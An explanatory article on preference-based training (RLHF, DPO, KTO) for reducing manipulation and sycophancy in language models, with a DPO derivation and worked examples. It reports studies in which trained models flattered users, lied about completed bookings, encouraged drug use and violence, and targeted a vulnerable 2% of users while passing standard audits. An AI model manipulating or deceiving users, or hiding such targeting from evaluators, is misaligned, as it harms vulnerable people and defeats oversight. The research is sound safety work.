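# Preference-based training methods for reducing manipulative behaviour in language models

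## Manipulation, preference pairs and model training

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Preference-based training methods change how such a model responds. The trainer compares two responses to the same prompt, records which is better, and adjusts the model to make responses like that one more likely. Developers mostly use these methods to make chatbots helpful. Researchers have also used them to reduce manipulation, since language models can learn to persuade people with invented evidence, pressure or flattery.

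### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and sycophancy

Suppose a language model acts for the seller of a house. The garage is 4.2 metres long, too short for the buyer's 4.8-metre estate car. The model's task is to get the buyer to make an offer.

It can do this honestly by giving the measurement, pointing out that the garage would still hold bicycles and a workbench, and showing that the price already allows for the garage's size. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call this rational persuasion, meaning influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They use "persuasion" more broadly, for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist.

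Manipulation is the bad part of that range. By their definition, an output is manipulative if it is likely to sway someone by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of the decision. Suppose the buyer has mentioned that his children are tired of moving between rented flats, and the model brings up the children each time he asks about the garage. Even if every sentence about the children is true, the effect is to keep him from thinking about the garage.

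Deception is manipulation that works by planting a false belief, as when the model writes that a family car fits easily in the garage. Sycophancy is agreeing with the user whatever the facts are. If the buyer remarks that the estate car will probably squeeze in, a sycophantic model agrees, and it would also have agreed if he had said the opposite. This can leave him with the same false belief as a lie would, but El-Sayed and colleagues list sycophancy among the things that build trust and rapport, which can serve an honest argument as well as a manipulative one.

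Philosophers often add that manipulation must be intentional and covert. Both conditions are hard to apply to a language model, because it is unclear what it would mean for one to intend something. The definition above avoids this difficulty because it depends on what an output is likely to do. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts a pattern as manipulative whether a developer designed it or it emerged from training. Labellers can only work with a definition of this kind, because they see only the text.

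### Judging the process or the outcome

These definitions concern how influence works. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish this process from its results, separating process harm from outcome harm, and either can occur without the other. A buyer who knew the exact length of the garage, bought the house anyway and then had his car stolen from the street has suffered a bad outcome after rational persuasion. A buyer who believed a lie about the garage but sold his car a month later has come to no harm in the ordinary sense, yet the lie bypassed his judgement.

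Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful manipulation by its process, as influencing a person's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason. Because this always does process harm, the paper uses "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. Outcome harm follows only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting change runs against the person's interests. The company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), uses a looser definition, altering thought and behaviour "in negative and deceptive ways", which makes deception sound essential, whereas the paper treats it as one form of manipulation among several. By contrast, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause,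 significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out.

The process view is more useful for training because trainers label responses before anyone has acted on them. Outcomes also vary from person to person. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a model that persuades people to count calories, which helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight. The process view still requires labellers to know something about the listener, because, as the same researchers note, a sound argument no longer counts as rational persuasion if it uses technical language the listener cannot follow.

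### A list of strategies

A list of strategies gives labellers specific things to look for in a sentence, which the phrase "bypassing judgement" does not. One such list recurs in much of this research. Yi Zeng and colleagues compiled its 40 persuasion techniques in 2024 for a study of how people can talk models out of their safety rules. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of the 40, "exploiting weakness", with three narrower entries, for a total of 42. It classes 31 as aligned, meaning acceptable, including logical appeals, statistics, expert endorsement, storytelling, compliments and encouragement. Of the 11 misaligned techniques, four are distortive (they tamper with the information) and seven are coercive (they pressure the person).

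| Kind | Strategy | What the seller's model might do |
|---|---|---|
| Distortive | False information | Invent a previous owner who kept a van in the garage |
| Distortive | Misrepresentation | Round the surveyor's 4.2 metres up to "about five" |
| Distortive | False promises | Offer to pay for an extension that the seller will never fund |
| Distortive | Rumours | Present neighbours' gossip about planning permission as an established fact |
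| Coercive | Threats | Warn that the seller will complain to the buyer's employer if he pulls out |
| Coercive | Social punishment | Tell him that his whole family will turn on him if he refuses |
| Coercive | Creating dependency | Steer him away from other advisers until he relies on the model for everything |
| Coercive | Belief coercion | Announce that he must now be 90% sure this is the right house |
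| Coercive | Authority impersonation | Write as if it were the mortgage lender, instructing him to proceed |
| Coercive | Procedural manipulation | Insist that the car fits unless he can prove otherwise |
| Coercive | Discouragement | Tell him he has never been any good at judging sizes |

Wei and colleagues worked mainly with models playing the prosecutor in historical criminal trials. They added belief coercion, authority impersonation and procedural manipulation to suit that setting, which is why these entries look odd in a house sale. The setting also shaped their test for false information, which counts any evidence that was not in the case file given to the model. This makes fabrication easy to check, but it also counts true facts from outside the file as fabrications. They do not present the list as complete.

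El-Sayed and colleagues reserve "coercion" for pressure that a person cannot resist, such as a threat of violence, and do not count it as persuasion. The seven strategies labelled coercive in the table are verbal pressure, which a stubborn buyer could resist. For training purposes, they count as manipulative persuasion, which means influencing someone by bypassing or subverting their judgement, for example through fabrication, pressure or the exploitation of a weakness.

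A response can use a technique from the list without anything being wrong with it. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for Zeng's 40 techniques in simulated everyday conversations where nobody had asked the model to persuade. They found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 model turns. The most common was the logical appeal, in 68.9% of turns, followed by framing (stressing the good or bad side of something), in 34.3%. Of 372 human replies to the same questions on Reddit, 63.4% contained a technique. A trainer who rejected every response containing a persuasion technique would therefore reject almost all of the model's responses.

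### Where the border is disputed

Researchers disagree about which persuasion strategies are manipulative. Wei and colleagues count appeals to guilt, fear and anger as aligned, along with scarcity and time pressure. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes guilt-tripping, fear-mongering and false scarcity in its list of 15 unethical strategies. Akbulut and colleagues look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, and false urgency or scarcity. So two models trained to avoid "manipulation" may have learned to avoid different strategies.

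Part of the disagreement disappears on a closer reading. A seller's model that mentions two other viewings tomorrow is using scarcity, but it is lying only if the viewings are invented. Otherwise it is telling the buyer something he needs to know. Liu and colleagues object to false claims of scarcity, and their definition of manipulative emotional appeals likewise mentions playing on guilt, sadness or anxiety without giving accurate information. Some disagreement remains, however, because the aligned list of Wei and colleagues also includes priming. They define it as the subtle and often unconscious activation of thoughts through small cues, and it is hard to see how that differs from bypassing someone's judgement.

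Emotion is the hardest case. Excluding it would be a mistake because, as El-Sayed and colleagues argue, rational thought should include relevant emotional information. Suppose thieves took two cars from the street last winter. A buyer should feel some unease about parking there, so a seller who mentions the thefts when praising a house's garage gives him a reason to value it. But if the buyer's car does not fit in the garage, the same true statement raises a fear that the house cannot relieve. An emotional appeal must therefore be relevant as well as true, and its relevance depends on facts about the listener that the sentence does not contain.

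Real messages also mix the two kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice" and describe a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise while body-shaming the client.

### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model receives an enormous amount of text. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers (there may be many billions) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, including honest and dishonest sales talk, because its training text contains plenty of both.

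The next stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same arithmetic to a smaller, selected set of prompts with example responses for the model to imitate. To teach honest selling, a developer collects examples of it. Wei and colleagues similarly fine-tuned models on 614 transcripts in which a judge model (a language model that scores or labels responses) had detected no misaligned strategy. SFT is limited because its data contains only examples to follow, with no bad responses marked as bad.

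A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the better response as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, if a home buyer asks about parking, the chosen response might say that the garage is 4.2 metres long, too short for his car, and that the street has free parking. The rejected response might falsely promise plenty of room and invent rival buyers to hurry him.

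The classic way to use such pairs goes through a reward model, a second model that gives each response a numerical score. Developers train it so that the chosen response in each pair tends to score higher than the rejected one. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

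Reinforcement learning (RL) then uses the scores to train the model. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the scores derive from human judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). El-Sayed and colleagues explain that another AI model can do the rating instead, or the developer can write a custom reward, for example one that deducts points for each manipulative strategy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the model on the pairs themselves.

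### Why pairs suit this problem

People can often tell which of two answers is more manipulative even when they could not write down a rule for telling. A rule against mentioning deadlines would forbid true and useful warnings. A rule against mentioning false deadlines would require knowing which deadlines are false, and would still allow a true remark that plays on an irrelevant fear. With a preference pair, the labeller only has to rank two answers to the same buyer about the same garage, both of which may contain a good deal of persuasion. Labellers also do not have to put a mixed message like the fitness coach's in a single category, because they can rank it below a version without the shaming and above one that is all shaming.

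Sorting responses into categories is difficult even for experts. Two annotators marked 53 model responses for the study by Poungpeth and colleagues. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.85 when all decisions were pooled, but only 0.60 when scores were calculated for each technique and then averaged. This suggests that they agreed well on the common techniques and much less on the rare ones.

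Comparing responses has its own weakness, because people do not always notice manipulation. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral response. The participants readily identified simulated authority, prying questions and an overconfident tone. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took these for normal chatbot behaviour. Some recognised the manipulative response but preferred it anyway because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. The wording of the question put to labellers therefore matters a great deal, since the response a person prefers may not be the less manipulative one.

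## How training on human approval can teach manipulation

Preference training reinforces whatever people approve of, and people sometimes approve of a response because it has misled or flattered them. Suppose the home buyer asks whether his estate car will fit in the garage, then clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under the answer. The garage's true length would disappoint him, so he prefers a promise of plenty of room, which he cannot check until he visits with a tape measure. If the model's developer trains it on such clicks, it becomes more likely to make the false promise, even though nobody asked for lies and the algorithm has no bug.

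Developers have reasons to use clicks anyway. Paid labellers are expensive, whereas users rate responses for nothing, and satisfied users tend to come back.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The conversations began from 128,000 different openings in four settings:

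- **Therapy.** The user describes a temptation, such as drugs, violence or theft, and likes a chatbot that supports it.
- **Booking.** The user wants a ticket, but the model's booking tool returns an error. The user cannot see the tool and dislikes hearing about errors.
- **Advice.** The user is wondering whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience in the simulation, which can raise their later ratings.
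- **Politics.** The user asks a question that gives away an opinion, and likes agreement.

In each round of training, the model talked to the users, and the researchers marked the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad rather than from pairs. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

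The original model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations, so training could reinforce bad behaviour only when the model happened to produce some. Its behaviour worsened within just a few rounds. The therapy chatbot began to encourage violence, drug use and theft, sometimes with practical tips. After an error, the booking assistant told some users that it had bought their tickets, and with others it kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong or asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the advice setting, the model left out the drawbacks of a harmful step, and many more users took it. The political chatbot, which was agreeable from the start, came to endorse even extreme views.

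Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, as did models trained with a different algorithm in preliminary runs. This supports the researchers' view that the feedback causes the behaviour and that any method good at raising ratings would produce it.

### Targeting a vulnerable 2%

Not every user would reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. They call a user "gameable" if harmful responses can win that user's approval. The background notes for gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes for the others implied independence.

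Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice. A model that treats both groups alike always loses approval from one of them, so a model that can tell them apart gets the highest ratings. In a follow-up test where the notes did not mention gullibility, the model still targeted gameable users by picking up on other differences between the groups.

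This kind of targeting is hard to detect. The researchers ran standard sycophancy and toxicity tests on their trained models, and the scores often barely changed even when all users in training had been gameable. When only 2% had been gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. An auditor who talks to the model as a typical user would not see the manipulation.

Paid labellers are a safer source of feedback in one respect. A model usually has no information about the labeller who will rate its response, so it cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn whatever works on labellers in general.

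### Safety data and judge models as safeguards

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing general safety data into every round. They took preference pairs from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU SafeRLHF, and split each pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training material. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem. Because the pairs covered safety in general, the result leaves open whether pairs that show the specific manipulation would do better.

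The second safeguard was a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which vetoed harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a simple question about harm, a written list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from lying about tickets, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is probably harder to detect, because a traveller soon discovers a missing ticket but may never suspect that a remark about the weather was manipulative.

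In the therapy and politics settings, the judge's vetoes removed much of the openly harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed. In the booking and advice settings, the judge often failed to recognise the manipulation.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even though it had been trained without written reasoning.

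No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. They showed that if some users reward harmful responses, training on their ratings can teach a model to find and exploit those users, but not how many real users behave this way. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study with human labellers, by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions.

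### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with a widely used product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

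OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this signal, combined with other changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

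Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers reported that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The user trial was a weak safeguard because a model that has learned to win users' approval will also do well in a trial that measures approval.

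This account is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company had changed several things at once and published no comparison with a model trained without the click signal. User feedback probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

### Do preference labels favour flattery?

Neither case involved ordinary preference pairs. To find out whether these favour flattery too, one needs a measure that works on personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to check against. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, provide one. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", meaning the image people want to have of themselves, and measure four forms of it:

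- **Validation** reassures users that their feelings or views are right.
- **Indirectness** hedges where clear guidance is possible.
- **Framing** accepts a doubtful premise in the question.
- **Moral sycophancy** sides with whoever is telling the story.

GPT-4o scored responses on the first three measures, and its labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators in at least 83% of cases. On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models validated the user in an average of 72% of responses, compared with 22% of human replies. The models were indirect in 84% of responses and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 21% and 60% for humans. For the moral measure, the researchers took conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and rewrote each story from the other party's side. The models told both parties that they were not at fault in 48% of cases.

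Cheng and colleagues then applied the first three measures to existing preference data. In pairs of responses to 1,445 advice queries, 38% of the preferred responses were validating, compared with 33% of the others, and 58% were indirect, compared with 54%. In a sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, 5% of the preferred responses were validating, compared with 4% of the others, and 47% were indirect, compared with 41%. Framing made no significant difference in either set. The labels therefore lean towards flattery, but only by one to six percentage points. These figures do not show how much training on the data changes a model.

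### Following sycophancy through the training stages

Measuring that change requires copies of the same model from before and after preference training, which few developers release. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found three open model families with published copies from each main training stage: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). The preference stage used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and a related method, APO, for SmolLM3.

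The researchers ran three tests at each stage. The first measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. The second measures how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated, where 50% is neutral. The third is an average of four ELEPHANT scores.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
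| Drops a correct answer | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Drops a correct answer | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
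| Social sycophancy | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It lowered the score in four and left it unchanged in one. In every comparison, the model's score after SFT was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes mainly from pretraining and SFT, and that preference training has a smaller and less consistent effect.

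They also looked for the source in the training data. They compared a model's internal activity when it agrees with a user and when it disagrees to extract a numerical pattern associated with sycophancy, then measured how strongly each dataset triggered that pattern. SFT data and preference data triggered it about equally per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets.

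This evidence is weaker than the evidence in the table. The highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consist of school mathematics problems. Typical examples have a Mr Johnson weighing his cattle or taking his children to the pool, and they do not seem sycophantic. The researchers note that high-scoring texts tend to contain named people and cheerful words, so the pattern may partly reflect tone. Strengthening the pattern inside the models made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic but had almost no effect on OLMo 3.

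### Whether the findings conflict

The measurements are consistent. Cheng and colleagues found that preferred responses are slightly more sycophantic than the alternatives, and Yang and colleagues found the same with their internal measure in the preference data of all three families. This bias in the labels does not necessarily change a model much, especially one that already scores near the maximum. After SFT, for example, all three models were indirect in 87% to 90% of their responses to general advice questions.

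Cheng and colleagues suggest that the lean may carry over into finished models' behaviour, but Yang and colleagues deny that it is the main cause. The averages in the table support the denial, but they hide some large changes. The social sycophancy average excludes indirectness towards Reddit posters whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. On those posts, DPO raised indirectness from 66% to 84% in OLMo 3 and from 67% to 83% in Tülu 3, though APO lowered it slightly in SmolLM3. DPO also reduced how often OLMo 3 accepted the poster's framing, from 88% to 71%. Preference training can therefore change particular behaviours considerably, making some worse and others better.

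Human approval may also have influenced these models earlier, during SFT. Language models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data. If they had learned flattery from human ratings, they could have passed it on through their example responses, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. None of the three families was trained repeatedly on clicks from its own users, which is the process Williams and colleagues simulated. The results are therefore evidence against the claim that ordinary preference pairs cause most sycophancy, but they do not rule out user feedback as a cause.

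### Persuasion after each stage

Sycophancy is only one way to influence people. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured how much a model's texts changed readers' political attitudes after each stage of training. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise still refused some requests to be persuasive. They then used SFT on persuasive arguments. Finally, they applied identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, to pairs of arguments for the same claim, choosing the argument in each pair that had persuaded earlier readers more.

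The researchers randomly assigned 835 people in the United States to read texts from one of the three stages, texts from GPT-4, or neutral texts. Each person read about ten political issues and rated their agreement before and after each text. The average shift was 0.103 points for the conspiracy-trained model and 0.178 after persuasive SFT, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. After IPO it was 0.185, which was not significantly different from the SFT result (0.03 standard deviations, p = 0.81). Texts from GPT-4, which was given a persuasive prompt and details about each reader, shifted agreement no more than the neutral texts did.

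This fits the finding that SFT accounts for most of the gain in persuasiveness, but it is weak evidence that preference training adds nothing. With about 175 readers in each group, a real gain of 0.2 standard deviations could easily have produced the same result. The preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the SFT examples, so the model had little new to learn in the last stage. The researchers also chose training settings for coherent output, not persuasive output, and did not preregister the study. They did not examine how the texts persuaded readers. Their pairs rewarded whichever argument had moved readers further, and invented statistics can move readers as much as true ones.

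## How direct preference optimisation changes a model

DPO changed some of OLMo 3's behaviours far more than others, and the DPO formula does not guarantee an even effect. The formula compares each response's probability with its probability before training, and uses only the difference between the change for the good response and the change for the manipulative one. It does not separately measure whether the good response has become more likely or how likely the manipulative one remains.

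### Probabilities of whole responses

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is usually tiny, so researchers use its natural logarithm, which turns the multiplication into addition. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of about 30%, the response has a log-probability of about −120. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely response. If two responses' log-probabilities differ by 1, one is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other. If they differ by 20, it is about 485 million times as likely.

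### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual aim of RLHF, which is a model that earns a high reward without moving far from where it began. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x. Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, which has usually been through SFT. The aim is then to maximise

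average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses the model writes, so it is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how heavily this difference is penalised. The penalty is useful because a reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data, and because without it the language model may end up giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

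This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In the best model, π*, the probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward r, then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), where π is the model in training. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other model does better.

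Suppose the seller's model can give only two answers about the garage. The reference model gives the honest answer 20% of the time and the manipulative answer 80% of the time. The honest answer earns a reward of 1 and the manipulative answer earns 0. With β = 1, the best model gives the honest answer 40% of the time. This rises to 65% with β = 0.5 and 99.98% with β = 0.1.

A real model has far too many possible responses for anyone to calculate Z(x), which is why RLHF has to approach the solution by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round instead:

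r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Now the reward is a function of the model. If a response has become likelier than it was under the reference model, its implied reward is high. Z(x) is still unknown, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the margin:

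m = β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

According to Bradley–Terry, the probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response is σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Training should make the recorded labels as probable as possible, so the DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(m), and the trainer minimises its average over the dataset. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the model and two from the reference model, and the model generates no text during training.

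The derivation assumes that the model can reach the ideal probabilities, but a real model may be unable to. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses and a single adjustable number. In that example, DPO could lower the average reward or even reverse a preference, depending on how often each pair of responses appeared in the data.

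### Beta and the weight of each pair

As in the original objective, a high β in the loss keeps the model close to the reference, because small changes are enough to bring the loss down. To reach a margin of 2 with β = 0.1, the log-ratio of the two responses has to move by 20 from its starting value. With β = 0.5, it has to move by only 4.

At each step, the training algorithm works out which small changes to the model's internal numbers would reduce the loss fastest. For one pair, the step is proportional to

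β × σ(−m) × (the change that raises log π(chosen) − the change that raises log π(rejected))

The middle factor, σ(−m), is the pair's weight. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, because the model and the reference are identical at first and the margin m is zero. The weight drops to 0.02 when the margin reaches 3.8 and rises to 0.95 when the margin falls to −3. Pairs with a large positive margin therefore have little effect on the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could break down without this weighting.

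Direct preference optimisation concentrates its weight on fewer preference pairs as training continues. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 general-purpose pairs and added up the weight each pair had received. After one pass through the data, the top tenth of the pairs had received about 11% of the total, close to an equal share. After three passes, the top tenth had received 44% in one model and 52% in the other.

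This means that another hundred examples of crude threats may add very little if the model has already learned to separate them from honest answers. Mislabelled pairs are a bigger worry. If a labeller marks a false promise as the chosen response and the model learns the opposite from the rest of the data, that pair's margin turns negative and its weight rises above 0.5, so DPO gives the mislabelled pair more weight than the pairs the model already ranks as labelled.

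### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model assigns a log-probability of −120 to the honest answer about the garage and −100 to the manipulative one. The table shows two results that training could produce.

| | Chosen (honest) | Rejected (manipulative) | Margin | Loss | Weight | Likelier response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −120 | −100 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | Manipulative, by e^20 |
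| Strong run | −122 | −140 | 3.8 | 0.022 | 0.02 | Honest, by e^18 |
| Weak run | −120 | −110 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 | Manipulative, by e^10 |

In the strong run, the implied reward is 0.1 × (−122 + 120) = −0.2 for the honest answer and 0.1 × (−140 + 100) = −4.0 for the manipulative one, a margin of 3.8. The loss has fallen by 97%, although the honest answer is about seven times less likely than before.

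In the weak run, the log-probability of the honest answer has not changed, and that of the manipulative answer has fallen by 10. The margin is positive, so standard training software counts the pair as correctly ranked. But the manipulative answer is still e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the honest one.

### Where the lost probability goes

Both answers became less likely in the strong run. Since probabilities sum to one, other, unlabelled responses became more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen responses' log-probability during such training. It is harmless if the probability shifts to other honest answers, such as the same facts in different words. They call it catastrophic if the probability shifts to answers with a very different meaning.

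Even e^(−100) is so small that no buyer would ever see either answer in the table word for word. The numbers still matter because responses share words and internal features, so lowering the probability of one response also lowers the probability of similar ones.

The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap. The rejected response's log-probability can also move further, since a log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit. In an example from *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Even if the chosen response became certain, its log-probability would rise by only 0.92. Lowering the rejected response's probability can bring the loss to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one.

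Razin and colleagues showed the effect by training small models on one prompt at a time, with one word as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while those of "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose.

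A simplified example shows how this can happen. Place the words on a line, with "Yes" at +2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. DPO pushes the model in the direction of the chosen word minus the rejected word. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, that direction is −2 − (−3) = +1. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most because it lies furthest in that direction. Real models represent words with thousands of such numbers, so the analysis by Razin and colleagues is more complicated, but it also predicts more displacement when the model represents the two responses similarly.

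They then tried a realistic case, using DPO to train two models that already refused most unsafe requests to refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and refusals counted as better. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. The training made both models more willing to help with harmful requests. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

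This is a risk for pairs of mixed messages like the fitness coach's. If both responses are manipulative in much the same way, training on the pair may shift probability to responses the labeller never considered, even if the ranking is sound. Razin and colleagues' experiments involved agreement and refusal, so they do not show how often this happens with manipulation.

In the refusal experiment, two remedies made refusal rates rise instead of fall. The first was to filter the training data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses. Razin and colleagues measured similarity from the model's internal activity, because counting differences in wording did not predict displacement. The second was to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability. This raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

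Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement is often harmless in ordinary use, since DPO does improve many models, but papers from 2026 still report it. *ACPO* (2026) reports that when a model that handles both images and text was trained with DPO, the implied reward of the chosen responses rose briefly and then declined steadily. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes both labelled responses becoming less likely while outputs the model already favoured become more likely. A model that already tends to flatter could therefore flatter more. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) explores replacement losses intended to avoid displacement.

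### High accuracy without a change in behaviour

The weak run has a different fault. If the two answers in the table were the only ones the model could give, it would still give the manipulative answer about 22,026 times out of 22,027 after training. If training had the same effect on every pair in the dataset, the training accuracy would be 100%, but a buyer would notice no difference.

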